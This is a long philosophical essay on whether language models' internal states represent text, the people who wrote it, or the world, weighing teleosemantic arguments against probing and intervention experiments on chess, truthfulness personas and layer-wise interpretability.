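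*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in two other reasoning models, which had to decode messages made of random nonsense words. QwQ-32B often generated doubts about its own decodings and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 solved the task, but its long reasoning repeatedly included doubts about the result because it "does not make sense in English". Models have improved since these tests, but a newer one that decoded everything perfectly wouldn't refute McCoy and colleagues' prediction, which applies only where a model still makes errors.

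These results are good evidence that the statistics of text influence what models write, but weaker evidence about the content of their states. A sentence about dogs climbing a jungle is improbable as text partly because dogs don't climb jungles, and a model with states about the world might avoid it for that reason. The shuffled sentences don't help distinguish the two views, because they describe no situation. One of GPT-4's counting mistakes fits the text view better. It correctly counted 30 letters in one list but also answered 30 for a list of 29. The number 30 is much more common in writing than 29, and nothing about the lists favoured it. Even so, a model could represent the list well enough and still favour a common number when it writes its answer.

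### Whether the goal fixes the content of the means

The loss scores the model's output, but the dispute is about states partway through the computation. Williams accepts that a purely pre-trained model might use the facts about capitals as an intermediate step. To continue a passage by someone bad at geography, it could start from the real capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a standard explanation of models' success is that they represent certain features of the world and use them to help choose what to write. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) defends the stronger claim that, on several leading theories of representation, there is good evidence that models' activations represent the world.

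Natural selection is a precedent for this reply. Its standard of success is surviving offspring, but a toad's worm-detecting cells are about something that helps the toad leave offspring, not about the offspring themselves. Similarly, a model could be judged on how well it predicts tokens and still have some states that are about floods.

The best reply for the text view is that worms played a different role in the toad's evolution than floods played in the model's training. A toad that had the same image on its retina but no worm in front of it would go hungry, and that would affect selection. Training depends only on the tokens, so the model would end up with the same weights if the text were the same but the flood had never happened.

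This is a strong argument, but it may apply to too many cases. A historian who learned about ancient Rome entirely from books would hold the same beliefs if the events had been different but the books were the same, yet her beliefs are about Rome. Defenders of the text view can reply that she already had thoughts about cities and wars before reading, and that she read to find out what happened. Their opponents would have to show that training on text alone can provide the kind of content the historian already had. One argument for this is that the most compact way to predict a large body of text is to use the facts behind it.

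Williams proposes an experiment to find out whether a model predicts text by using real capitals or word associations. The two differ because in many texts "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust the states in one layer to match the real capitals more closely, separately adjust them to match the word associations, and compare the effects. For a model with no fine-tuning, the right measure is whether it assigns higher probability to likely tokens, not whether its answers are true. If matching the real capitals helped more, Williams would conclude that the model relies on a step that corresponds to them, even though its overall task is only to predict text.

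A defender of the text view could still say that the researchers used too crude a word statistic, and that a subtler one would match the states better than the capitals do. Simple counts of which names occur together are not the only candidate. But if the subtler statistic has to agree with the real capitals even where the most common word pairs don't, it begins to look like a roundabout description of the capitals. A rule that prefers natural contents, such as Schulte's, would then count against it.

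## The view that the states are about writers

In the example of Australia's capital, a model with no other information does best by matching how often people write "Sydney" and "Canberra". But a geography teacher and someone who has never looked at a map usually write differently long before they name the capital, and a model that can use the earlier text to tell them apart can predict the name better. The view that the states are about writers holds that pre-training mainly selects for this ability, because the best way to predict a text is to model whoever is writing it. On this view, the flood state is about someone's belief that a river has flooded.

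### Text as a mixture over writers

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, claims that models, in predicting the next word, sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person who wrote a passage, or of people the passage mentions. Writers form intentions to communicate based on their beliefs and desires, but the training text contains only the passages they write as a result. Andreas also claims that the model's representations affect its output much as a person's intentions affect what the person writes. On this account, the model as a whole has no beliefs, because the people who wrote the training text contradict one another. Beliefs belong only to the individual people the model imitates.

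Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express human text as a mixture over the hidden states of its authors, such as their emotions, beliefs and goals. If there are only so many kinds of writer, w, the formula is a sum:

P(next words | text so far) = Σ P(w | text so far) × P(next words | w, text so far)

The first factor is how likely each kind of writer is, given the text so far. The second is how likely that kind of writer is to continue with the words in question.

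Suppose that experts and people who believe a common myth are equally likely to have written a passage. It contains a sentence that experts write with probability 0.9 and believers with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule gives

P(expert | sentence) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

If experts give a true answer to a later question 95% of the time and believers 20%, reading the sentence raises the predicted chance of a true answer from 57.5% to about 76% (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.7625), even if the sentence has nothing to do with the question. In passages that contain the sentence, a model that makes this update has an average loss of 0.55 on whether the answer is true, compared with 0.63 for a model that stays at 57.5%.

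This doesn't show that a model needs a state for the writer. The formula is a law of probability and would also hold if w stood for the topic of the passage or the weekday on which someone wrote it. A model could also have learned directly that true answers tend to follow such sentences. But going through the writer takes fewer links. Linking each of 1,000 telltale sentences directly to each of 1,000 questions takes a million links, while linking them all to a single state for "expert" takes 2,000. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives a related reason. It defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Because these stay the same, inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict.

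Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, similarly describe chatbots as playing a role without settling on one character. They compare this to twenty questions. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without picking an object at the start. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different one. In the same way, the text so far is compatible with many characters, and each new sentence rules some out. But Shanahan and colleagues say they don't mean to imply that the model represents these characters internally, so someone who thinks the states are about text could accept their whole account.

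### Writers who tend to be right

Prompts can change how truthful a model is without giving it any relevant facts. Andreas describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues with TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Under the mixture formula, the prompts changed which kind of writer was probable.

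*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain how a model could separate truth from falsehood when its training text isn't labelled as true or false. No writer is right about everything, so the model has to connect writers who are right about different subjects. The paper suggests that a model can group these writers into a truthful persona because they share features, such as a formal style.

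In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, and trained probes on its states before it had written an answer. The probes predicted whether the answer would be true better than chance but far from reliably, with an F1 score (which reflects both missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%. The researchers also trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on the others, which concerned unrelated facts. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers reduced them to 10%. Training on ordinary quiz questions didn't help. They conclude that the model already had a truthful persona and that training made it use it more. Part of the gain may have come from Alpaca learning to answer "no", which they note is often right because many of the questions assume something false. On a different set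 of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

The researchers had more control in an experiment with small models that they trained from scratch on equations. A label before each equation named the agent who wrote it. Every operator had two readings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose at random which one counted as true. In one version, some agents nearly always used the true reading of every operator, and others nearly always used the false one. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators.

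The researchers then tested the models on an operator they had never seen a particular agent use. In the first version, the models extended the agent's habits to it, giving true answers for truthful agents and false answers for untruthful ones. In the second version there was no such pattern. The models gave false answers even for the most truthful new agent, because the agent it most resembled had used the false reading.

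Chance decided which reading was true, so true equations differed from false ones only in which agents wrote them. The models therefore learned truth as a fact about groups of writers, as the writer view predicts. Before the model wrote an answer, probes could recover both the true answer (with 92% to 100% accuracy) and the false one (79% to 96%), whichever agent the equation came from. The model seems to have worked out both answers and used the agent to choose between them. Real models don't get a label for the writer, so they would have to infer the writer from the text.

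### Reading the writer from the states

Andreas tested that kind of inference with an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 articles. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on the articles without author labels. A linear probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's state at the fifth token of an article. When he started the network from the average state for one type, 89% of what it wrote fitted that type. But an "author" here is only a list of statements, so a state that recorded which list an article drew from would produce both results without being about anyone's beliefs.

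In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews written by real people, without the star ratings. As Andreas reports, the value of a single unit predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and holding that value high or low made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. The unit may track what the reviewer wanted to convey, or just the presence of favourable language. A paid reviewer who hated the product but praised it would produce the same value in both cases, so the experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities. It does count against the view that the unit tracks the reviewer's real opinion.

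Chess players have ratings that measure their skill, so a model's states can be compared with something outside the text. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million games, without including the players' ratings in the input. A probe on the model's states could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe on a model with random weights reached 69.3%, so training added about 21 percentage points.

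Karvonen then averaged the states separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference as a skill vector. On boards that began with 20 random moves, the model beat a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish 16.7% of the time. Adding the skill vector to the states raised the win rate to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 5.9%. Karvonen suggests that the random opening looks like the work of poor players, so the model goes on to predict poor moves. This is the best evidence that a model uses an estimate of who produced the text, because changing the states changed how well the model played.

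The evidence about more personal attributes is weaker. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimated the ages of 300 authors in a synthetic corpus from a model's recurrent state, a running record of the text so far that some models keep. The average error was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for guessing the median age. But estimates from a state that only preserved words typical of older or younger people would also beat guessing the median.

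*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this alternative on an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who probed a chat model for its user's age, gender, education and social status. Their best probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, and a classifier given only the wording of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations had been written to display these attributes, so the probes can't establish that the model represents its user, though it may still do so.

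Work on personas in pre-trained models often concerns the people in a text instead of its author. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had OLMo-3-7B continue stories about a character named Alex, who meant harm in some and not in others. The difference between the model's average states in the two cases gave them an "evil" vector. They could extract such vectors after only 0.22% of pre-training, and adding them to the fully trained assistant made its own answers more evil. So the vector may be about people's characters in general, but Alex is someone the text describes, and the result therefore doesn't favour the view that the states are about the writer over the view that they are about the world the writer describes.

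This evidence doesn't settle the flood case, because a model could have one state for the writer's skill or age and a separate state about the river. The closest experiment is by Li and colleagues (2021), which Andreas counts as evidence that models represent beliefs. The researchers used probes to read from a model's states whether a beaker in a laboratory text was full or empty. After they edited the state to "empty", the model never wrote an instruction to pour the beaker out. But the writer's belief about the beaker always matched its condition in the text, so the state could be about either.

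Novels are also a problem if the state is about the writer's beliefs, because a novelist who describes a flood doesn't believe that one happened. The writer view can avoid this problem if the state is instead about the writer's intentions, which Andreas's account also includes. Novelists, liars and honest reporters all intend to present a flood to their readers. Of the ten passages in the earlier example, seven have a writer who believes in the flood and nine have a writer who presents one. The tenth is the automatic bulletin, which has no writer. If the state is about intentions, the writer view leads to nearly the same verdicts as the text view, and the lie no longer counts as a mistake.

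### Whether modelling writers means modelling the world

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, denied that language models have a world model in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). "You're mimicking things that have a model of the world: people," he said. He argued that a world model would predict what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. He added that a language model never gets feedback from the world on whether its output was right.

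Sutton was replying to Patel's suggestion that a system would have to build a model of the world to emulate the trillions of tokens of text on the internet. The mixture formula helps to explain why it might. Even if a model has worked out that the writer is an expert who gives true answers 95% of the time, it can't predict what the expert will say about the capital of Australia without "Canberra", which the second factor in the formula has to supply. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pre-training teaches models to simulate many personas, one of which fine-tuning later selects and refines. But they also hold that good prediction requires factual knowledge and an understanding of everyday physics. It is harder to model a writer without also modelling the world when the writer understands the world well.

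A chess experiment tests whether this extends to writers with a poor grasp of their subject. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a model that takes a chess position and a skill rating and predicts the move a person with that rating would make, mistakes included. They chose positions where it predicted a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Probes for 172 facts about the position, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating. If the states were about the position as the imitated player sees it, facts that weak players miss should have been harder to detect at low ratings. Retraining only the final layer, which turns states into moves, raised the model's share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

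So a state can represent a threat that the imitated player has overlooked, and such a state isn't about that player's beliefs. This is a serious problem for a simple version of the writer view, though the experiment gave the model an easier task than ordinary text does. Maia-2 receives the position and the rating directly and doesn't have to infer either. It also has to imitate strong players with the same weights, so a defender of the writer view could say that the state is about what strong players notice.

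The defender's more general reply is that the world enters the model only as writers take it to be. Joshi and colleagues in fact count a text as truthful if it agrees with what most experts on the subject accept. If all the experts shared a mistake, a perfect imitation of them would repeat it, and training would reward the repetition. Once the writer's belief is fixed, whether the river really flooded makes no further difference to what she writes:

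P(words | belief, flood) = P(words | belief)

This reply also threatens the writer view. Once the words are fixed, what the writer believed makes no further difference to training, so the same reasoning would imply that the states are about text. A defender of the writer view therefore needs a reason to single out beliefs over both words and floods. One possible reason is that the writer's belief still matters for predicting the next words even when the earlier ones are known, because it helps to produce those too. It is the nearest common cause of the text the model has seen and the text it has to predict.

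That works for one writer with a settled belief. It works less well when three witnesses quoted on the same page report the flood independently, since no single person's belief caused all three reports, or when a reporter describes the river as she watches it. Her next sentence depends partly on what the water does next, and she has no belief about that yet. In both cases, the nearest common cause of all the words is the river.

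## The view that the states are about the world

When several witnesses independently report a flood, or a reporter describes the water as she watches it, the words are related because they all depend on what the river is doing. Philosophers who hold that some states are about the world start from such connections. They say that text carries information about the things people write about, and that training keeps the states that pick up this information because it helps with prediction. On this view, a state that picks up information about the flood is about the river, even though the model has never had contact with one.

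### Information and a history of selection

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, final version 2026) gives the most detailed account. The paper uses "referential grounding" to mean the link between a representation and the thing in the world it refers to. Researchers also use "grounding" for connecting a word to an image, other words or a database entry, but this doesn't explain what connects those things to the world. Cojocariu thinks the vector grounding problem remains unsolved but agrees that only referential grounding is relevant to it.

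In their account, a state refers to something if it meets two conditions. First, the state carries information about the thing, because a causal process makes the two correlate. Second, selection has given the state the function of carrying that information. This requires that the system has used the information and that this use helps explain why the state is still there.

The causal process can be long and indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it, because what they heard or read goes back to people who had dealt with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is in a similar position. The model depends on people for its link to uranium, but this doesn't mean that the content of its states depends on someone interpreting them. A reader relies on other people in the same way, and her thoughts would be about uranium even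 if nobody interpreted them.

They add that the arrangement of words also carries information. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened, and words for closely related things tend to appear near each other in a sentence. A system that learned only how people arrange words would therefore learn something about how the world is arranged.

The comparison with uranium is imperfect because a reader, like the historian of Rome, doesn't start from text alone. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière call a model's complete dependence on other people's reports a substantial difference from the biological case. This dependence doesn't break the causal chain, so the first condition can still hold.

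The second condition is harder to meet. Every effect carries information about its causes, so the flood state even carries some information about whether the newspaper's website was working that day. Only selection can single out the flood from everything else the state correlates with.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models to show how much depends on history. The first has random starting weights that happen to match those of a fully trained and fine-tuned model. It would produce the same text, but its states wouldn't be about anything, because nothing selected them. The second reaches the same weights through pre-training alone, so its states would have only the content that pre-training can supply. Probes and interventions would give identical results on all three models, so no experiment on the finished weights can show by itself what training selected a state to do. The view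 that the states are about the world therefore also needs an argument about the training.

### Proximate and ultimate functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next token a model's proximate function, and success at it depends only on tokens. A model's ultimate functions are the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing real events accurately, and success at these can depend on the world.

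*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) similarly argues that describing these systems by their training objective leaves out too much, because people use them for things like jokes and advice. But people use a model this way only after pre-training, so their purposes can't explain which internal states pre-training kept.

The clearest case of an ultimate function comes from fine-tuning for factual accuracy, which favours states that help the model get the facts right. In pre-training, the goal is to predict tokens rather than to describe rivers, so if the model tracks rivers at all, it does so as a means to predicting tokens.

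Neander's rule, which favours ends over means, doesn't show that the state is about the words still to come. The rule is for choosing among the causes of a state, and those words haven't caused anything yet. A state can also have a function of its own that serves a further goal, as the toad's worm-detecting cells do. The argument from pre-training therefore requires only that individual states have the function of tracking things in the world, even if describing the world isn't the ultimate function of the whole model.

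### Why tracking situations is cheaper

Grindrod took Coelho Mollo and Millière to accept, in an earlier version of their paper, that pre-training alone doesn't give a model functions that involve the world. In the later version, they argue that it sometimes can.

The argument begins with the fact that people can describe a situation in many ways, so there are far more wordings than situations. Suppose a passage reports 20 yes-or-no facts about a river in a fixed order, and there are ten ways to word each answer. There are 2^20 possible situations, or about a million, and 10^20 ways to describe each one, which makes about 10^26 possible passages.

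A model could learn what follows these passages by memorising each one with its continuation. It could also work out the facts from the words and use the facts to predict the continuation. The facts would then be latent variables, quantities that the model doesn't observe directly but that help explain and predict what it does observe. To predict this way, the model has to learn 400 phrases (20 facts, two answers to each and ten wordings of each answer) and what tends to follow each situation. Even if every situation had its own unrelated continuation, the model would have only about a million continuations to learn, compared with 10^26 passages to memorise. This reduces the number of items to learn by a factor of roughly the number of wordings per situation.

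Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training puts strong pressure on a model to develop states that track latent variables. They cite a proof that minimising the prediction loss is equivalent to compressing the text as far as possible. They argue that if a structured part of the world produced the text, the best compression follows that part's causal structure. A state that training kept because it tracks floods would have the function of tracking them, so it would meet the second condition.

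Gradient descent rewards economy only indirectly, because the loss measures prediction errors and not the number of weights a model uses. The pressure towards economy comes partly from the limited number of weights and partly from new passages. With 10^26 possible passages, nearly every one the model encounters will be new. Memorised passages are little help with new wordings, so the model benefits from a state that tracks the situation, which helps however the situation is worded.

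Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that this happens in limited domains and contexts. In their blog post, they make the argument "more tentatively" than the one from fine-tuning and call it most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games. A board game has a fixed set of pieces, positions and legal moves, while ordinary text has few rigid rules. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained to predict moves in Othello.

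Games are also easier because the distality problem hardly arises in them. An accurate list of the moves determines the position on the board, so a model that correctly works out the position from the text has also worked out the real position. This doesn't hold for an event such as a river flooding, because sentences about the river don't determine whether it flooded.

Even where the argument works, the variables that training favours needn't match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may track features of the world that matter for prediction without dividing the world up as people do. For example, a single state might stand for floods, burst mains and leaking roofs if the same words tend to follow all three.

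Coelho Mollo and Millière's second argument is based on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Researchers have given a model colour words paired with numerical colour codes and asked for the code of another colour. The right answer depends on the colour, so the task involves the world. On one theory of in-context learning, the model performs something like an optimisation as it processes the examples, and they think this could select states that serve the task. This probably doesn't count as selection in the teleosemantic sense, because the states last only as long as the passage, so a state that helped has no later copies whose existence its success could explain.

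### Predicting what produced the text

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, went further, telling Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced the token. He accepted that prediction is statistics, but argued that compressing those statistics requires understanding what in the world creates them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, develops the same idea in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He describes text as the shadow of the causal processes that produce it, and argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but the model sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors. Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers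 and news stories about events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Even a perfect model of a scientist's beliefs before an experiment might not predict the results she will report, because she doesn't know them yet, but a good enough model of the experiment might. This is a point in favour of the view that the states are about the world rather than about the writer.

But these claims are about what the training task would reward, and actual models may fall well short of that. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers. A commenter on his post objected that training a system to predict doesn't determine what kind of system the training produces. A model that can't work out a result can still lower its loss by spreading its probability over the plausible ones.

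The argument from compression supports the view that models have states about people, including a text's writer, as well as about things like rivers and experiments. Sutskever said that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas could all be deduced from next-token prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests that the most efficient compression of a text may encode its author's beliefs and intentions, and that predicting passages about physical scenarios may favour latent variables for causality and intuitive physics.

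*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, offers a picture with room for both. It treats a predictive model as a model of the world together with a "camera", the process that turns what happens in the world into the data that the model sees. For a language model, this includes what people choose to write and what developers collect. In symbols, the picture is roughly

P(text) = Σ P(world) × P(text | world)

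where the sum runs over the ways the world might be and the second factor describes the camera.

The picture has a consequence for the flood state. Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance that the river has flooded, and a local newspaper would print "The river has flooded" with probability 0.9 if it had and 0.02 if it hadn't. After reading the sentence in the newspaper, the model should raise the chance to

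(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.31

In a novel, the sentence is equally likely whether or not any real river has flooded, so the chance of a real flood should stay at 1%. A state about the real river should therefore depend on the source of the text. If the flood state is just as strong in a novel as in a news report, it is better interpreted as a state about what the passage describes, and the model would need another state to represent what has really happened.

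### The case from several theories

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein collect five conditions from different theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy all of them. The conditions are that the model's internal states carry information about the world, affect its output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors the structure of what they represent, and were produced by a selection process. Natural selection works on random mutations, while gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because both processes provide a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

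Defenders of this view answer the worry that a model has only indirect contact with the world by pointing to long causal chains and to the example of a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both the barometer's reading and the coming storm, so the reading can represent the storm although neither causes the other. Similarly, if heavy rain leads a forecaster to predict a flood, the forecast could link a model's state to a flood that hasn't happened yet.

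When several theories agree, it is more credible that the states represent something, but most of the five conditions can't determine what the states represent. A state that carries information about a flood usually carries even more about the sentence reporting the flood, and the state can affect the output whatever it is about. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone doesn't determine what a state refers to, because different things can share the same structure. They also consider it an open question exactly what in the world the models represent.

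The selection condition could decide whether the states are about text or the world. But Goldstein and Levinstein say that the function of a model's weights depends on how they help minimise the loss, which is defined over tokens. They bring in the world as a means of lowering that loss.

### From useful to selected

The view that a model's states are about the world needs more support than the claim that tracking the world would help prediction. Gradient descent might never produce a state that tracks the world, or might produce a collection of shortcuts instead. Experiments can check whether either happened. It is harder to establish that training kept an existing state because it tracks the world.

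A fishing net with a wide mesh keeps large fish. If all the large fish in a lake are old, the net keeps old fish, but only because they are large. Similarly, training could keep a state that tracks floods only because the state tracks a pattern in the wording that goes with floods. Williams takes this side, arguing that the probability of words is what drives the changes to the weights.

Grindrod imagines a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. He thinks a model trained on this language would plausibly predict its text very well. If a few hidden variables generated the text, the argument from compression would still apply, and training would favour states that track those variables, even though the text would describe no floods or other events for the states to be about.

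Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that these states fail the first condition, because the text carries no information about floods. That is a fair reply, but it means that selection can't explain why one state is about floods and another isn't, since training could proceed in the same way on the artificial language as on English. The difference has to come from the causal chain, which in English includes the sentence and the reporter's belief as well as the flood.

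The argument from compression doesn't show which of these links holds either. In the example of the 20 facts, a state for "this passage affirms a flood" groups the same wordings as a state for "the river has flooded", so it gives the same compression. The argument is a reason to doubt that a model memorises individual wordings, but a state that tracks a regularity in the text across all of them would help prediction as much as a state about the world.

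"The river burst its banks" and "Water is over the levee" share almost no words, yet similar words follow both. A defender of the world view can argue that the simplest explanation is that people use both to describe floods. Facts also combine in ways that no stock phrase covers. Suppose a passage says that the water stood at 3 metres on Monday and is rising by half a metre a day, and that the levee is 5 metres high. The water should reach the top on Friday. A model that tracks the water level can predict this even if these numbers never appeared together in its training data. A pattern in the wording could predict it equally well only if the pattern included the arithmetic of rising water, and it would then be hard to distinguish from a water level.

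This is a good answer to the claim that the states record only which words go together. It doesn't show that the state is about a real river, because the same passage could appear in a novel and the water would still reach the top on Friday. The state could be about the water level in the situation the passage describes, whether or not that situation is real. The experiments on ordinary text that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite have the same limitation. The states found in those experiments carry information about the entities in a discourse, which may not exist.

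The defender can connect the described river with real ones by pointing out that fiction borrows its regularities from the world. Floods in novels spread over low ground and drive people from their homes because real floods do, and novelists expect their readers to know this. Real floods therefore help to explain why the flood state is useful even in a novel. But this explanation depends on how floods generally behave, and hardly at all on whether a particular river flooded last night. It supports the claim that the model has a state about floods in general better than the claim that the state is correct only when the river in the passage has really flooded.

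## The view that there is no single target

The cases for text, writers and the world rest on the assumptions that a state such as the flood state has a single target and that people have a word for it. Both could be false. After training, there may be no fact about whether the state is about the flood or the report of it. Different states in the same model may have different targets. A state may also have definite content that matches no human category. These three claims are independent, so evidence for one doesn't support the others.

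### Indeterminate content

Dretske accepted indeterminacy for organisms that have only one way to detect something. According to Garson, he wrote in 1986 that they have "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation". A language model receives only tokens, but under Dretske's rule different wordings count as different ways to detect something, so the only question left open is whether the model's state is about the flood or the writer's belief. Someone who accepts indeterminacy can say that no fact favours either one, because the flood and the belief nearly always occurred together in training.

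Philosophers disagree about whether this result is a defect. Artiga counts indeterminacy among the most prominent objections to theories that explain content through natural facts, and developed his own version of teleosemantics to remove it. Others think it is a mistake to ask for one exact content of a simple system. Nothing a frog does depends on the difference between a fly and a flying piece of food, so its signal doesn't have to mean one rather than the other.

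Papineau has also doubted whether it is appropriate to talk of representation outside language and everyday psychology. He traces the representational powers of beliefs and desires to specific features that not all simple biological systems share. If a model's states lack those features too, there may be no clear answer to whether they have content.

The comparison with the frog is limited because a model can continue a news report and a novel differently, and can write about a character who believes in a flood that never happened. Its output therefore sometimes depends on the difference between a flood and a belief in one. The flood state could still be indeterminate if other states track that difference.

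A state with indeterminate content can still be wrong. Suppose there is no flood, the reporter correctly writes "The river has not flooded", and the word "not" has no effect on the state. The state is wrong whether it is about the text, the writer or the river. In the earlier cases of the burst main, the lie and the missed flood, whether the state is right depends on which of the three it is about, so it is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

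The indeterminacy view predicts that nothing in the model uses the difference between the candidate targets. If researchers found one state for passages that affirm a flood and another for real floods, each with its own effect on the output, it would be hard to maintain that training left no difference between the two. Finding only one state would be weaker evidence for indeterminacy, because someone who thinks the states are about text would expect the same result.

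### Different targets in different layers

In a toad, the retina's signals could be about light and the muscles' signals about movement, while the signals of the T5(2) cells in the midbrain are about worms. Teleosemantics allows this because each state can have its own function. The layers of a language model might likewise have different functions, so that their states are about different things.

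*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Claude models from the company Anthropic, describes the two ends of the process. At the first layer, a state contains little more than the identity of the current token. At the last, multiplying the state by a fixed matrix gives the scores for the next token. To examine the layers in between, the researchers developed a method called the Jacobian lens. They calculated how a small change to a state would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averaged the result over a corpus of 1,000 prompts:

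J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), with t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying a state by this average and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lists from the middle layers included "halfway" and "done". Neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer, so the middle states in this example were neither copies of the input nor predictions of the next word. In the final few layers, the lists switched to the next token. The lists from roughly the first third of the model were too noisy to interpret.

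Anthropic adds that once "France" is active in these states, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The same state can therefore help produce "Paris", "euro" or "Europe", which is a reason not to treat it as a prediction of any one word. But when the researchers blocked the states that the lens picks out, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, which suggests that much of ordinary prediction doesn't depend on them.

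Other models show a similar progression. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) counted features in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Features are directions in a model's states that respond to particular things. The paper reports few features for the content of the next token before layers 15 to 17, about 1,500 at layer 17 and 3,500 by layer 24. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the outer layers mostly preserve and pass on features of the input, while the middle layers represent rules in a way that depends less on the particular words.

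In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues translated the states at each layer of four open models into guesses about the next token. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of those early guesses had changed by the last layer. The researchers explain that early layers haven't yet gathered much context, so they rely on how common each token is. This method turns every state into a guess about the next token, so it can't show whether the state is also about something else.

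They also ran an intervention that didn't depend on this translation. They took a state from a sentiment question, which the model had to answer with "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still chose A, B, C or D, but when they did it in a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". So only the late states controlled which kind of answer the model gave.

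The information that a model's internal states carry can change without shifting from text to the world. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) had a model with a 2,000-token vocabulary complete three-token patterns. Under the rule ABA, the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. An example with different tokens showed which rule applied.

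Under ABA, the token in role A is also the right answer, so a probe trained on these patterns could learn to detect either the role or the answer. Testing the probe on ABB, where the right answer is the token in role B, shows which it learned. In layers 0 to 4, the probes tracked the role every time. Their score for the role fell to 71% in layer 5 and 27% in layer 6, and from layer 7 onwards they tracked the answer every time. But a token's role in a pattern and the token that completes it are both facts about text.

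The same is true of the current token and the next one. Evidence about the first and last layers therefore doesn't favour either the writer or the world as the target. The flood state is useful across many wordings and possible next words, so it is probably in the middle layers, where its target is still disputed.

Dividing the states this way could explain why evidence for different views seems to conflict. If GPT-4's miscount of 29 letters as 30 arose only in its last layers, a probe on the middle layers should find 29 even when the model writes 30. The chess experiment with Maia-2 fits this pattern, since retraining only the final layer greatly increased the model's share of best moves. If a model relied only on word statistics, the probe would find no correct count.

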